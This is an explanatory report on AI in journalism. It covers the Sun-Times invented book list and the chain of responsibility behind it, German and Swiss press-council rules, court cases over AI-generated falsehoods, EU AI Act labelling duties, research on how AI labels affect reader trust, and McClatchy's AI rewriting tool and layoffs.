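On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* included "Heat Index", a 64-page summer guide that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had carried three days earlier. Ten of the 15 books it recommended did not exist, including *Tidewater*, a climate novel it attributed to Isabel Allende. *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (Miller, 2025) reports that 404 Media could not trace a professor cited in the guide's article on hammocks. A book blogger pointed out the false titles on 19 May, and the next day they were national news.

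Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had put the guide together in February for King Features, a company owned by the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. He told 404 Media that he sometimes used AI for background and always checked it, but had not this time. He said the mistake was "on me 100 percent". In an email to the radio network NPR, quoted in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, he said the *Sun-Times* was not at fault and had trusted the content it bought.

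King Features accepted less responsibility. It said that it had a strict AI policy, that the freelancer had not disclosed his use of AI and that it would no longer work with him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The statement left open who at King Features had edited the section, if anyone had. The company's chief executive declined to comment, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*.

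The *Sun-Times* circulation department had bought the guide to save money. Nobody at the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, read it before publication. Victor Lim, an executive there, told 404 Media that the company had "falsely made the assumption" that King Features would have edited it. The newspaper did not tell readers that outsiders had produced it, and had recently cut its editorial staff by 20 per cent, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025).

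Chicago Public Media accepted responsibility for the errors and for hiding where the section came from. It did not charge subscribers for the edition, and it now has a standards team review bought-in content with newsroom editors. Its chief executive, Melissa Bell, listed her own quick approval of the deal as one of five human mistakes. In an apology quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, she wrote that people, not AI, had submitted the stories and put them in print.

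The newspaper's journalists had no part in the guide, and their union said its members hadn't known about it. The *Inquirer*'s newsroom wasn't involved either, but its editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the use of AI a "serious breach" of the paper's policies and said the paper was looking for better ways to vet supplements.

A quick search for the titles would have exposed the list at any of these stages, but each company relied on the one before it. Kennedy, in *AI roundup*, doesn't blame the two newspapers' editors, since the guide came from a respected company, and argues that King Features should have edited it thoroughly. That is fair to the editors, who never saw the guide, but the managers deserve some blame for putting their newspapers' names on dozens of pages without finding out whether anyone had checked them.

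### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers at least four different relationships, and a single error can raise all of them.

| Kind | Who makes the complaint | Who usually has to answer | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Anyone, to a press council | The publication | A public reprimand |
| Legal | The person or company harmed, in court | The publisher, sometimes the author too | An injunction, a correction, damages |
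| Employment | The employer | The journalist | A warning or dismissal |
| Commercial | A customer or business partner | The company named in the contract | A refund, compensation, the end of the contract |

Suppose a newspaper prints an AI-drafted story about the Aldbrook flood wall that wrongly says a local builder has a conviction for fraud. A press council could reprimand the newspaper, the builder could sue, and the editor could discipline whoever approved the draft. The newspaper could also complain to the AI supplier, but it would probably get little compensation. In their standard terms, AI suppliers generally tell customers to check the output and limit what they themselves have to pay, though a large publisher may be able to negotiate.

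The answers can differ because each kind of responsibility has its own test. A German court can forbid a newspaper to repeat a false claim even if nobody was careless, while damages normally require fault. The newspaper may therefore lose in court even though its reporter followed every rule. In the *Sun-Times* case, the consequences were ethical and commercial, because crediting Isabel Allende with a novel she never wrote embarrassed the newspaper but gave few people a reason to sue.

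### The German press council

Germany's press council, the Presserat, judges complaints against its own code, the Pressekodex. It can't impose fines, and its heaviest sanction is a reprimand, which the publication is supposed to make public.

The German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat) reprimanded the magazine *Lisa* in December 2023 for a special issue with 99 pasta recipes, according to its *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023). AI had generated both the recipes and the pictures of the dishes. The council ruled that the pictures should have been labelled as symbolic illustrations and that leaving out the label misled readers. It did not object to the recipes, because the press code requires no label on AI text, although a cook might care more about whether anyone had tested the recipes.

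On 18 September 2024 the German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat) added two sentences to the preamble of its press code. They make everyone who has committed to the code ethically responsible for all editorial content, however it was made, and expressly include artificially generated content. In the council's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024), its spokesman Manfred Protze explained why it still saw no need for a label on AI-generated text. When the council judges a complaint, he said, it doesn't matter who produced an article or with which tools, because the newsroom bears the full duty of care. Pictures are different, because an artificial one can give the impression of showing something real.

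This reasoning works for ordinary errors. A wrong count of flooded homes is the same error whether a reporter or a model wrote it, and an AI label would not excuse it. The reasoning works less well when the supposed author is part of the falsehood. Business Insider's German site published an AI-written first-person account, under a woman's name, of how working from home with a toddler had been fulfilling but lonely. According to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026), the council found a serious breach of the duty of care, along with breaches of the duties to be truthful and to correct errors.

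The council could reach that decision without a general duty to label AI text, because the site had claimed an experience that nobody had had. The newsroom later deleted the article, but deleting an article doesn't tell its readers what was wrong with it. The case of the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* raises a similar question about honesty towards readers. According to *KI und die neuen Grenzen im Journalismus* (Niewendick, 2026), it opened a debate about texts secretly written by AI.

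Another decision from the same session is relevant to the *Sun-Times* case, although it concerned hidden advertising, not AI. The magazine *TV Digital* had printed health pages from Onmeda, another product of its publisher, and argued that its editors weren't responsible for them. The council ruled that they were. Given that ruling, a German newspaper that printed a list of invented books could hardly avoid responsibility by blaming its supplier.

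How much a reprimand matters depends on whether anyone hears of it. *„Besonders dreist“* (Martens, 2026) reports that by late August 2026 the *Berliner Zeitung* had received five reprimands that year and had neither responded to nor published any of them. *„Digitale Leichen“* (Mey, 2026) argues that the council's own rules also keep reprimands of online articles almost invisible. The preamble makes clear who is responsible, but a publisher that doesn't mind criticism can ignore a reprimand.

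### The Swiss rules

The Swiss Press Council's separate AI guidelines, adopted on 17 January 2024, also leave ultimate responsibility with people, but they give more detail on how journalists should work. Journalists should use AI text only with restraint and review it strictly before publication. They have to know, assess and name its sources, as they would for any other article. They may not enter confidential data into an AI program unless they control what happens to the data.

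The German rule and the Swiss recommendation differ most clearly on labels. The Swiss recommendation is to mark AI content and state where and how AI was used. A newspaper that published an accurate, carefully checked AI draft about the flood wall without a notice would therefore meet the German rule but not the Swiss recommendation.

The German council's preamble binds whoever has committed to the code, in practice publishers, while the Swiss council's guidelines name journalists and editors. A Swiss reporter whose employer requires AI drafts is therefore personally responsible, at least on paper, for a process someone else designed. But she can also cite the guidelines when she asks for time to review the drafts.

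### False AI statements in court

The clearest recent rulings on false AI statements concern search engines rather than newspapers. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled in a case that two related publishing companies had brought against Google. A Google search for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam" had produced an AI overview that described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. The companies said the AI had mixed them up with unrelated businesses. Their lawyers complained on 2 February, and by their account a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

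The court ordered Google to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Search engines and hosting services are normally liable for other people's content only if they know it is unlawful and fail to act. But SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement, because it was continuous text in Google's own words, gave advice and made claims that were not in the linked pages. The judges also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal.

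The outcome can depend on how far an AI text departs from its sources. Four days later a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about overviews that named cheap imitations of a company's perfumes. Those overviews had largely repeated what the search results showed. In a case closer to the one in Munich, the regional court in Aachen issued an injunction against Google's AI Mode, which had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the doctor complained on the day he learned of it and that Google declined to act.

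In May 2025 a state court in Georgia, in the US, gave more weight to warnings when it ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement in an answer to a journalist. One of its reasons was that a reasonable person who had seen ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. If he had published it, he would have been making the false claim himself, to readers who had not seen the warnings.

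These rulings apply to newspapers only by analogy, but they suggest that publishers would have difficulty blaming the software for errors. If a search company is responsible for text that its AI assembled from other people's pages, a newspaper will find it hard to deny responsibility for an article under its own name. Responsibility is less certain for newspapers' chatbots, such as those that Norwegian outlets ran during the American election. Unlike a corrected article, a chatbot may repeat the same falsehood in other words, which is why the Munich court did not accept that switching off a single answer was enough.

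### The rule that a person must check

Newsroom guidelines usually deal with such risks by requiring a person to check AI output. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat that output as unvetted source material, and the German news agency dpa promised that year that a person would make the final decision. Others ban AI text from some contributors. The *New York Times* tells freelancers not to submit anything that AI has generated, modified or enhanced. King Features had a similar ban when it distributed the list of invented books, but without checks a ban depends entirely on the writer's honesty.

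Requiring human review doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses a tool called the Content Scaling Agent to rewrite reporters' stories for different audiences. In April 2026 the *Sacramento Bee* used it for an article on sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake. The newspaper removed the line without publishing a correction.

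The amount of work matters as much as the rule. Suppose an editor has to approve 200 AI drafts in an eight-hour day, each with twelve claims that take a minute apiece to check:

time available per draft = 480 / 200 = 2.4 minutes

drafts she can check fully = 480 / 12 = 40

Her name is on all 200 drafts. If 4 per cent of them contain an error, 8 are faulty, and on average 6.4 of those are among the 160 she can only skim.

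An editor who approves AI-written stories can be said to answer for them as an editor-in-chief answers for a whole newspaper without reading every line. But an editor-in-chief also hires people, sets deadlines and can hold a story back. An approver who can do none of this takes the blame for errors when somebody else decided how many stories she had to approve. Founders of AI-run outlets who put their own names on every story at least decide how many stories there are. For approval to mean something, a publisher would have to limit the number of items per editor and let her refuse any beyond that limit.

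EU law also gives publishers an incentive to keep the rule in name only, since its duty to disclose AI text has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. In American defamation cases, the rule could hurt a newspaper that skipped the check its own policy requires, because it would probably find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

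### The last person in the chain

Critics argue that the checking rule mainly serves to blame whoever handled the text last, although managers choose the tool and the pace. Telander wrote in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* that everybody blamed everybody else "down the food chain" for the invented books. According to CJR, McClatchy reporters now have to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves. In Germany, according to *Grenzen der KI im Journalismus* (2026) in Menschen Machen Medien, published by the media section of the union ver.di, more and more publishers use AI without binding rules, which leaves staff to work out for themselves what counts as enough checking.

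Publishers reply that checking has always been part of a journalist's job. When the *New York Times* corrected an AI-made quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre, it said in a note that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. McClatchy's Greg Farmer said that the *Bee*'s journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual", and that the newspaper changed it because an editor found it unclear which witness had made a statement. A McClatchy negotiator told the union that the tool lets journalists spend more time on original reporting.

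The reply is convincing when a reporter chose the tool and could have checked the result in a minute, as with the Poilievre quotation. It is much weaker at McClatchy, where the company introduced the tool and reporters did the review on top of their other work. Farmer's answer even uses their review to defend the company.

Buscaglia's case lies between the two. He chose to use AI and did not tell his client. But the guide promised 303 things to do, according to the magazine's account quoted in *The Atlantic takes a look at the Sun-Times AI fiasco* (Miller, 2025). Checking each for five minutes would have taken about 25 hours. His name was on most of the guide's articles, which should have led an editor at King Features to ask how he had managed so much work.

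Reminders about AI rules can also go to the people with the least power. Shortly after the Poilievre correction, the *Times* emailed its freelancers about its ban on AI text, although its Canada bureau chief had written the corrected article. The newspaper said the email had nothing to do with recent events. Bell is the exception among these managers because she named her own approval as one of the mistakes, but the freelancer was the only person any of the companies in her case publicly dropped.

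## Should readers be told when AI was used?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required a notice on realistic AI-made pictures, sound and video, and on AI-written text about public matters that nobody has properly checked. An AI draft that an editor has reviewed needs no notice. Experiments suggest that people trust material less when they know AI was involved, so publishers who add a notice anyway may be at a disadvantage.

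### Article 50(4), clause by clause

The rule, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, binds "deployers", organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that when a newspaper's journalists use AI, the deployer is the publisher, not the journalists. A company that only distributes AI material made by others isn't a deployer either. If a European newspaper had bought the summer guide with the invented books, any duty to label it would probably have fallen on the supplier or its freelancer.

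The first clause covers deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include subjects that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic AI picture of a flooded street counts even if there is no such street, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The clause applies even if the publisher did not mean to deceive anyone. The publisher must also consider its whole foreseeable audience, including children and others who may be easier to fool.

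Minor edits such as colour correction or noise reduction don't turn a recording into a deepfake, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may make it one. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a podcast that clones its presenters' voices to discuss the news. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional can use a more discreet notice, but news reporting can't. Readers must be able to see or hear the notice without special tools, so an invisible watermark isn't enough.

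The second clause covers AI-generated or AI-altered text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The Commission takes this to include local politics, health, consumer safety and any cultural development that people might debate. One of its examples is an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council's decision. A news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user falls outside the clause because it isn't published. A separate paragraph of Article 50 requires chatbot makers to let users know they are dealing with AI.

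The third clause, the editorial exception, removes the duty to label text if two conditions hold. A person must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exception doesn't apply to deepfakes, so an editor's approval doesn't remove the duty to label a deepfake news video.

According to the European Commission, review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts. A spell-check, a second AI system, a written policy or a cursory approval does not count. The publisher should also make it easy to find who holds editorial responsibility and how to reach them.

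This is stricter than much newsroom practice. An editor with more AI drafts to approve than she can check will only skim some of them, and the skimmed drafts on matters of public interest would need labels. Redazione Zero, the Italian outlet that publishes articles no person has read, can't use the exception.

The exception also stops applying if AI changes the substance of a text after an editor has approved it. A newspaper that approves one article and then uses software to rewrite it for language learners or specialists therefore has to review or label each version. That could become expensive for personalised news, because each additional audience means another version to check.

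Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a publisher has kept to these conditions, because readers see the finished article and only the newsroom knows how long the editor spent on it. In *KI im Mediensektor*, Meyer (2026), who directs the media authority of the German state of Saarland, expects authorities to spend years in legal proceedings over violations.

### Dates, guidelines and the EU code

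Article 50(4) applies from 2 August 2026, according to RTR (2026), Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator. Makers of AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with a related rule that requires them to mark their systems' output in a form software can read.

The European Commission approved the text of its guidelines on 20 July 2026 but planned to adopt them formally only when all language versions were ready (European Commission, 2026). Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists the guidelines as adopted and offers 23 language versions. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the law authoritatively. Nobody yet knows whether a court would agree that an AI draft that someone has only skimmed needs a label.

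The European Commission also released a voluntary code of practice on 10 June, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Publishers and other deployers who sign it must use an icon that the Commission designed or an equivalent label, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. The Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as a way of showing compliance, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

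### Three levels for German broadcasters

On 3 December 2026, the German public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, together with VAUNET, the association of private broadcasters, presented joint guidelines on how media companies can apply Article 50(4). According to ZDF's *Öffentlich-rechtliche und private Medien stellen gemeinsame Leitlinien für KI-Kennzeichnung vor* (2026), the guidelines aim to let audiences recognise material that AI has made or substantially changed and that could be mistaken for reality.

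La Rocco's *KI-Kennzeichnung* sets out the three levels of labelling. At the first, a broadcaster needs no label because AI mainly helped with preparation, made insignificant changes or produced something that can't mislead. This level also covers text on matters of public interest if editors have checked it and take responsibility for it.

The second level is a general notice, for example in the credits, in a presenter's introduction or on a web page about the broadcaster's use of AI. It applies to images, audio and video that could be mistaken for real but don't significantly affect the content, and to AI material in obviously artistic or fictional programmes.

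The third level requires a label on the item itself for other realistic AI images, audio and video, and for text on matters of public interest if no editor has checked it. Each company applies the model on its own and may go further, since the guidelines describe only a minimum.

A case's level depends on how the broadcaster used AI. The table applies the three levels and the Commission's examples to five common cases.

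| Case | Likely level | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Article that software has spell-checked | No label | The software also rewrites the substance and no editor checks the result |
| AI summary of a report on the Aldbrook council | No label, if an editor has checked it | Nobody checks it: label on the item |
| AI translation of a written interview | No label, if somebody has reviewed it | Nobody reviews it, or a cloned voice speaks the translation: label on the item |
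| Photorealistic AI image of the flood in a news report | Label on the item | It is clearly a drawing: no label |
| News video from which AI has removed a person | Label on the item | AI has only reduced the noise: no label |

None of the five falls clearly into the middle level, which suits things like a realistic artificial street scene behind a programme's title. This level is the riskiest legally. The AI Act requires a clear notice no later than the viewer's first exposure to a deepfake, so a sentence on a separate web page might not be enough if a court decided that the street scene was a deepfake. Broadcasters can avoid the problem only by judging correctly which images are incidental.

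In February, ZDF's news programme *heute journal* used AI-generated images without clear labels in a report on the American immigration agency ICE. *ARD, ZDF und private Medien geben sich KI-Richtlinien* (Knauth, 2026) reports that ZDF apologised and tightened its internal rules. The new guidelines would put such images at the third level, but the broadcast had broken ZDF's existing standards, so a missing rule did not cause the mistake.

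### Are the rules too lax?

*KI drin, aber nicht drauf*, an opinion piece on the German media-criticism site Übermedien, argues that the agreement is too lax. It says readers can't tell where AI was involved or whether a newsroom would have mentioned it. Labelling practices differ so much between newsrooms that ChatGPT or Claude may still have played a part in an article that carries no notice.

The guidelines largely leave this problem unsolved for text. Articles drafted by a model and approved by an editor appear without labels, just like articles a reporter wrote alone. The German press council doesn't require labels on AI text either, and American newspapers rarely add them.

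The broadcasters argue that labelling every use of AI wouldn't automatically help audiences, because a notice on everything loses its meaning. They also hold people responsible for the journalism, whatever software they used. Bretschneider (2026) similarly argues in *Bitte die Realität kennzeichnen*, an editorial in an Austrian trade magazine, that the label "AI-generated" is informative only as long as it is unusual. She half-jokingly suggests labelling reality instead, with the words "no added AI". Meyer supports labels but expects users to like them about as much as cookie notices.

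Most British journalists use AI for something at least once a week, so a notice for every use would soon appear on most stories and tell readers almost nothing. This is a good argument against labelling a spell-checked article, but it is less convincing for an article that a model drafted from a press release. If the press release is about a flood, for example, readers may reasonably want to know that nobody rang the families whose houses were flooded. An AI label would at least prompt them to ask, though a human rewrite of the same press release could have the same fault.

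A publisher could answer part of the objection without labelling each item. It could publish a page listing the tasks it gives to AI, who checks the results and which tasks it never delegates, so that curious readers could learn what a missing label means. The guidelines allow this but don't require it for text that editors have checked.

### What labels do to trust

Researchers measure the effect of a label by randomly assigning people to see the same material with or without it. Any systematic difference between the groups' answers then comes from the label.

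Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, tested how readers in the United States respond to AI labels on real AI-generated news articles. People who saw a label trusted the organisation behind the article less, by about half a point on an 11-point scale, but did not rate the article itself as less accurate or less fair. The loss of trust was mostly among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. When the article also listed the sources used to generate it, most of the loss disappeared.

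*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

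They traced the effect to people taking the label to mean that AI had written the whole item without human supervision. That is close to what an AI label legally implies in the EU for text on matters of public interest, since the law requires one only where nobody has properly checked the text. The label therefore misleads mainly when a careful publisher adds it voluntarily. For example, a newspaper that puts "AI-generated" on a translation its editor has checked line by line may lead readers to think that nobody looked at it.

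A label's wording can also blur the difference between how something was made and whether it is misleading. Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, tested nine labels on more than 5,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Participants applied "AI generated" to material made with AI whether or not it was misleading, but linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" more closely with misleading material. A publisher should therefore avoid "manipulated" when disclosing a harmless AI illustration, and shouldn't rely on "AI generated" to warn readers of a fake.

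These results suggest that a notice such as "AI translated this interview; an editor compared it with the original" would reduce trust less than an icon alone, because it corrects the assumption that makes readers lose trust. The EU icon is easier to recognise, but it can't show which task AI did or who checked the result. A longer notice helps only if people read it, and experiments that show participants the notice probably overstate how many would.

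The experiments took place in 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people used AI themselves, and familiarity could since have changed readers' reactions in either direction. The experiments also measured answers minutes after a single exposure, and none followed subscribers for a year to see whether an AI label led them to cancel or whether they got used to it.

### What audiences say they want

People want to know when AI was used, even though knowing makes them more suspicious. In Toff and Simon's study, more than 80 per cent of respondents thought news organisations should tell readers when they had used AI.

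German audiences accept some uses of AI more readily than others. The ifak institute surveyed 1,063 German speakers aged 16 to 69 online between 14 and 19 April 2026 for *Wahrnehmung von KI in Programm und Werbung* (2026), a study by ARD's advertising company, ARD MEDIA. It found that 64 per cent considered it acceptable for AI to help journalists with research. But 56 per cent objected to AI-generated images or videos in news reports, 64 per cent to AI choosing which news they see and 66 per cent to realistic-looking material that isn't real.

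These answers fit the broadcasters' model fairly well, because it puts no label on research help and the clearest label on realistic fakes. The fit is worse for recommendation software, which almost two thirds of respondents disliked and which the deepfake and text rules don't cover.

The study also shows why audiences depend on notices, as 65 per cent were often unsure whether a person or AI had made something, and only 36 per cent thought they could recognise AI material in the news. The share who were often unsure was highest among those aged 60 to 69, at 75 per cent. ARD MEDIA asked for opinions and didn't test whether people could actually recognise AI material.

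Its summary adds that consumers expect clear labelling in advertising. In the same part of the survey, 45 per cent agreed that a brand using AI in its advertisements looks modern, and about 25 per cent that it looks credible. A publisher might worry about a similar trade-off, although people expect different things from advertisements and news reports.

Trust in AI answers is low. Hölig, Behre and colleagues (2026), in *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026*, surveyed 2,001 adult internet users in Germany in January. Fifty-eight per cent said they could usually trust most of the news they use, compared with 24 per cent for news in search engines and 13 per cent for chatbot answers. An "AI-generated" label above an article may make readers think of a chatbot, although the effects in the experiments were far smaller than the gap between 58 and 13 per cent.

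### The cost of openness and the cost of being caught

Publishers can lose readers' trust immediately if they label AI use, but they may lose more if they hide it and somebody finds out. The experiments support the first claim, at least for short-term reactions to a plain AI label.

The best evidence that disclosing AI use lowers trust comes from outside journalism. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that use AI at work, such as professors, analysts and investment funds. Those who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who didn't. In the final experiment, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. These results support the dilemma as publishers usually describe it, but a newspaper has a different relationship with the public from a professor who marks essays with AI, so the findings may not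 apply to news.

Cases from journalism are weaker evidence on this point. ZDF apologised for its immigration report, Ars Technica withdrew an article, and Business Insider's German site received a reprimand for an invented mother's story. In each case the published material was also false or misleading, so secrecy alone can't explain the damage. An accurate, well-checked article might cause much less anger if readers learned a year later that AI had drafted it. No one measured trust in these outlets before and after the incidents.

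A publisher that cared only about its reputation would have to weigh the certain cost of a label against the uncertain cost of exposure. Suppose that openness costs half a point of trust and exposure costs two points, both invented figures. Secrecy is then cheaper as long as

chance of exposure < 0.5 / 2 = 25 per cent

For a single article the chance is probably much lower, given how little AI use anyone detects. It rises with every hidden use. If each article has a 1 per cent chance of exposure and the chances are independent, then after 30 articles the chance that at least one has come to light is

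1 − (1 − 0.01)^30 = 26 per cent

At that point, secrecy is the worse choice. In the example, openness reduces trust only once. If every labelled article reduced trust a little more, secrecy would remain the better choice for longer. Better detectors would make it the worse choice sooner, because they can also check the old articles in a newspaper's archive.

A publisher that only tries to maximise trust also overlooks whether readers are right to trust it. If a publisher posts AI text that nobody has checked, a label that makes readers trust the text less has worked. A publisher that has checked its text has more reason to fear the label, but it can list its sources, which restored most of the lost trust in Toff and Simon's experiment.

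## What is AI doing to journalists' jobs?

AI labels matter to journalists as well as readers, because a reporter's name can appear above text written by software. At McClatchy, an American chain of 29 daily newspapers, this practice started a labour dispute in spring 2026. In September the company laid off more than 90 unionised staff, but the timing alone does not show that the dispute led to the layoffs.

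That reading combines three separate claims. The first is that AI does tasks people used to do, which is true of transcription and need not eliminate jobs. The Associated Press cut no jobs when it automated its earnings stories. The second is that employers cut jobs because of AI, which is true only if they would have kept the staff without it. The third is that newsrooms shrink because they are losing money, and AI then covers part of the missing work. In that case the jobs would have gone anyway, although managers may cut sooner or deeper if AI seems able to do the missing reporters' work.

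### The Content Scaling Agent

A bot at McClatchy's *Miami Herald* began writing about house sales in 2021, and in 2025 the paper hired an "AI-assisted reporter" to oversee AI-made material. An employee told Mills Rodrigo (2026), for *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, that by July 2026 this person was simply reporting on real estate.

McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent, introduced in early 2026 and running on Anthropic's Claude, went much further. According to TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory*, an editor enters links to one or more published McClatchy stories, then picks up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool can also produce a bullet-point summary, a video script, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. In April the *Herald* used it to turn a story of nearly 1,100 words, about a supermarket chain that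 might remove the scales customers use to weigh themselves, into a 212-word summary that linked to the original.

Reporters had rarely written such second versions themselves, so the tool mostly added output. Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, told staff on 17 March that "we need more stories and we need more inventory", meaning more space to sell to advertisers.

Nelson also wanted reporters' names on the new versions because he thought the names would show Google that the articles had authority. On 27 March, 31 of the 35 union members at the *Sacramento Bee* told management that they would withhold their bylines from anything the tool produced. According to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*, they relied on a contract clause that lets reporters take their names off a story in protest. The *Bee*'s editor accepted this, and the paper credited these articles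 to an editor, with a note about AI.

At papers without such a clause, reporters had less say. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told the March meeting that the company would keep their names on the AI versions. Whether readers learned who had written an article therefore depended partly on a labour contract.

Unions in Miami, Sacramento and Kansas City also filed grievances, formal complaints that an employer has broken its contract. Many McClatchy contracts require notice, normally 30 days, before the company introduces new technology. The *Bee*'s newsroom had learned of the tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary. Unions at the *Idaho Statesman* and four papers in Washington state filed grievances too, Mills Rodrigo reports. On 26 May journalists at the *Statesman* walked out over pay, their contract and AI, according to the broadcaster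 KIVI.

### The September layoffs

On 10 September McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and media workers at 17 publications. That was 40 per cent of its unionised workers according to the NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026), and about 30 per cent according to Noveck's *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (2026). Neither share includes editors outside the union or cuts at the 13 papers without a union.

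The *Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. The *Miami Herald* lost its city hall reporter, and its Spanish-language sister paper, *El Nuevo Herald*, lost all its writers. Tacoma, in Washington state, no longer has a McClatchy reporter dedicated to city hall, the county government or local schools.

McClatchy's management gave financial reasons for the layoffs, writing in a memo that revenue from consumers had fallen by 41 per cent while spending on local news had stayed flat (Patton, 2026, *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*). Greg Farmer, the executive vice president of local news, told staff that the company had deliberately maintained its investment in local reporters for five years but could not continue where subscribers showed too little interest. An unnamed person close to the decision told the *New York Times*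 that the layoffs were not about AI.

The Idaho union then put a formal question to McClatchy, which answered that inability to pay wages was not the reason. American labour law gives employers an incentive to avoid pleading inability to pay, because those that do so in bargaining generally have to open their books to the union. The answer therefore leaves the real state of McClatchy's finances unclear.

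Eight weeks later, McClatchy's executives sounded much less secure. In a recording obtained by Keierleber (2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*), they told staff on 6 November that paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17 per cent in a year and unique visitors by 39 per cent. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, presented "Project Catalyst", a plan for AI agents to take over repeated tasks, including some of the company's core functions. He said it could "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". Four new websites publish AI-generated articles alongside sponsored content, covering crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports.

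The Content Scaling Agent probably didn't replace the people who left. It rewrites finished stories, so it needs reporters to supply them, and it can't sit through a council meeting in Tacoma or call a councillor afterwards. AI doesn't seem to be filling the gap in coverage either, because McClatchy's new sites cover different subjects from the reporters it dismissed. McClatchy did cut local reporting while it kept spending money on AI, and its executives expect AI to do more of the company's work. Only its internal budgets could show whether it would have kept some of the 90 without its plans for AI.

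### Job cuts and their stated causes

According to a widely quoted figure, job cuts in American radio, television, newspapers and digital media rose by 18 per cent from 2024 to 2025. RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (2026) takes this figure from Cision's survey report. In the same survey, the share of journalists who named shrinking resources as a top challenge rose from 29 to 49 per cent in a year, while the share who used no AI fell from 33 to 21 per cent. Concern about resources and use of AI therefore rose together, which is consistent with all three claims about AI and jobs.

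No reliable figure shows how many news jobs have been lost to AI. The best-known count of AI job cuts, from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, covers every industry. American employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and attributed 28 per cent of them to AI (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21 per cent of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same data. Cuts attributed to AI rose 160 per cent from a year earlier, while total announced cuts fell 41 per cent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These figures imply that AI's share was about 5 per cent in the same months of 2025.

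Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI relies on the reasons employers give. A company that wants to impress investors may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while a publisher whose union contract forbids layoffs caused by AI has an incentive to give another reason. The count could therefore be too high for the economy as a whole but too low for newspapers.

The reasons for five large American job cuts in 2026 differ a good deal. The table's reasons for the *Washington Post* cuts come from EMARKETER's *The Washington Post lays off 30% as AI erodes search traffic*, those for the broadcaster Scripps from Agility PR Solutions' *August 2026, Scripps cuts jobs in streaming, automation, AI push* (2026), and the rest from Noveck's report for the AP.

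| Employer | What it cut | Reasons it gave | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
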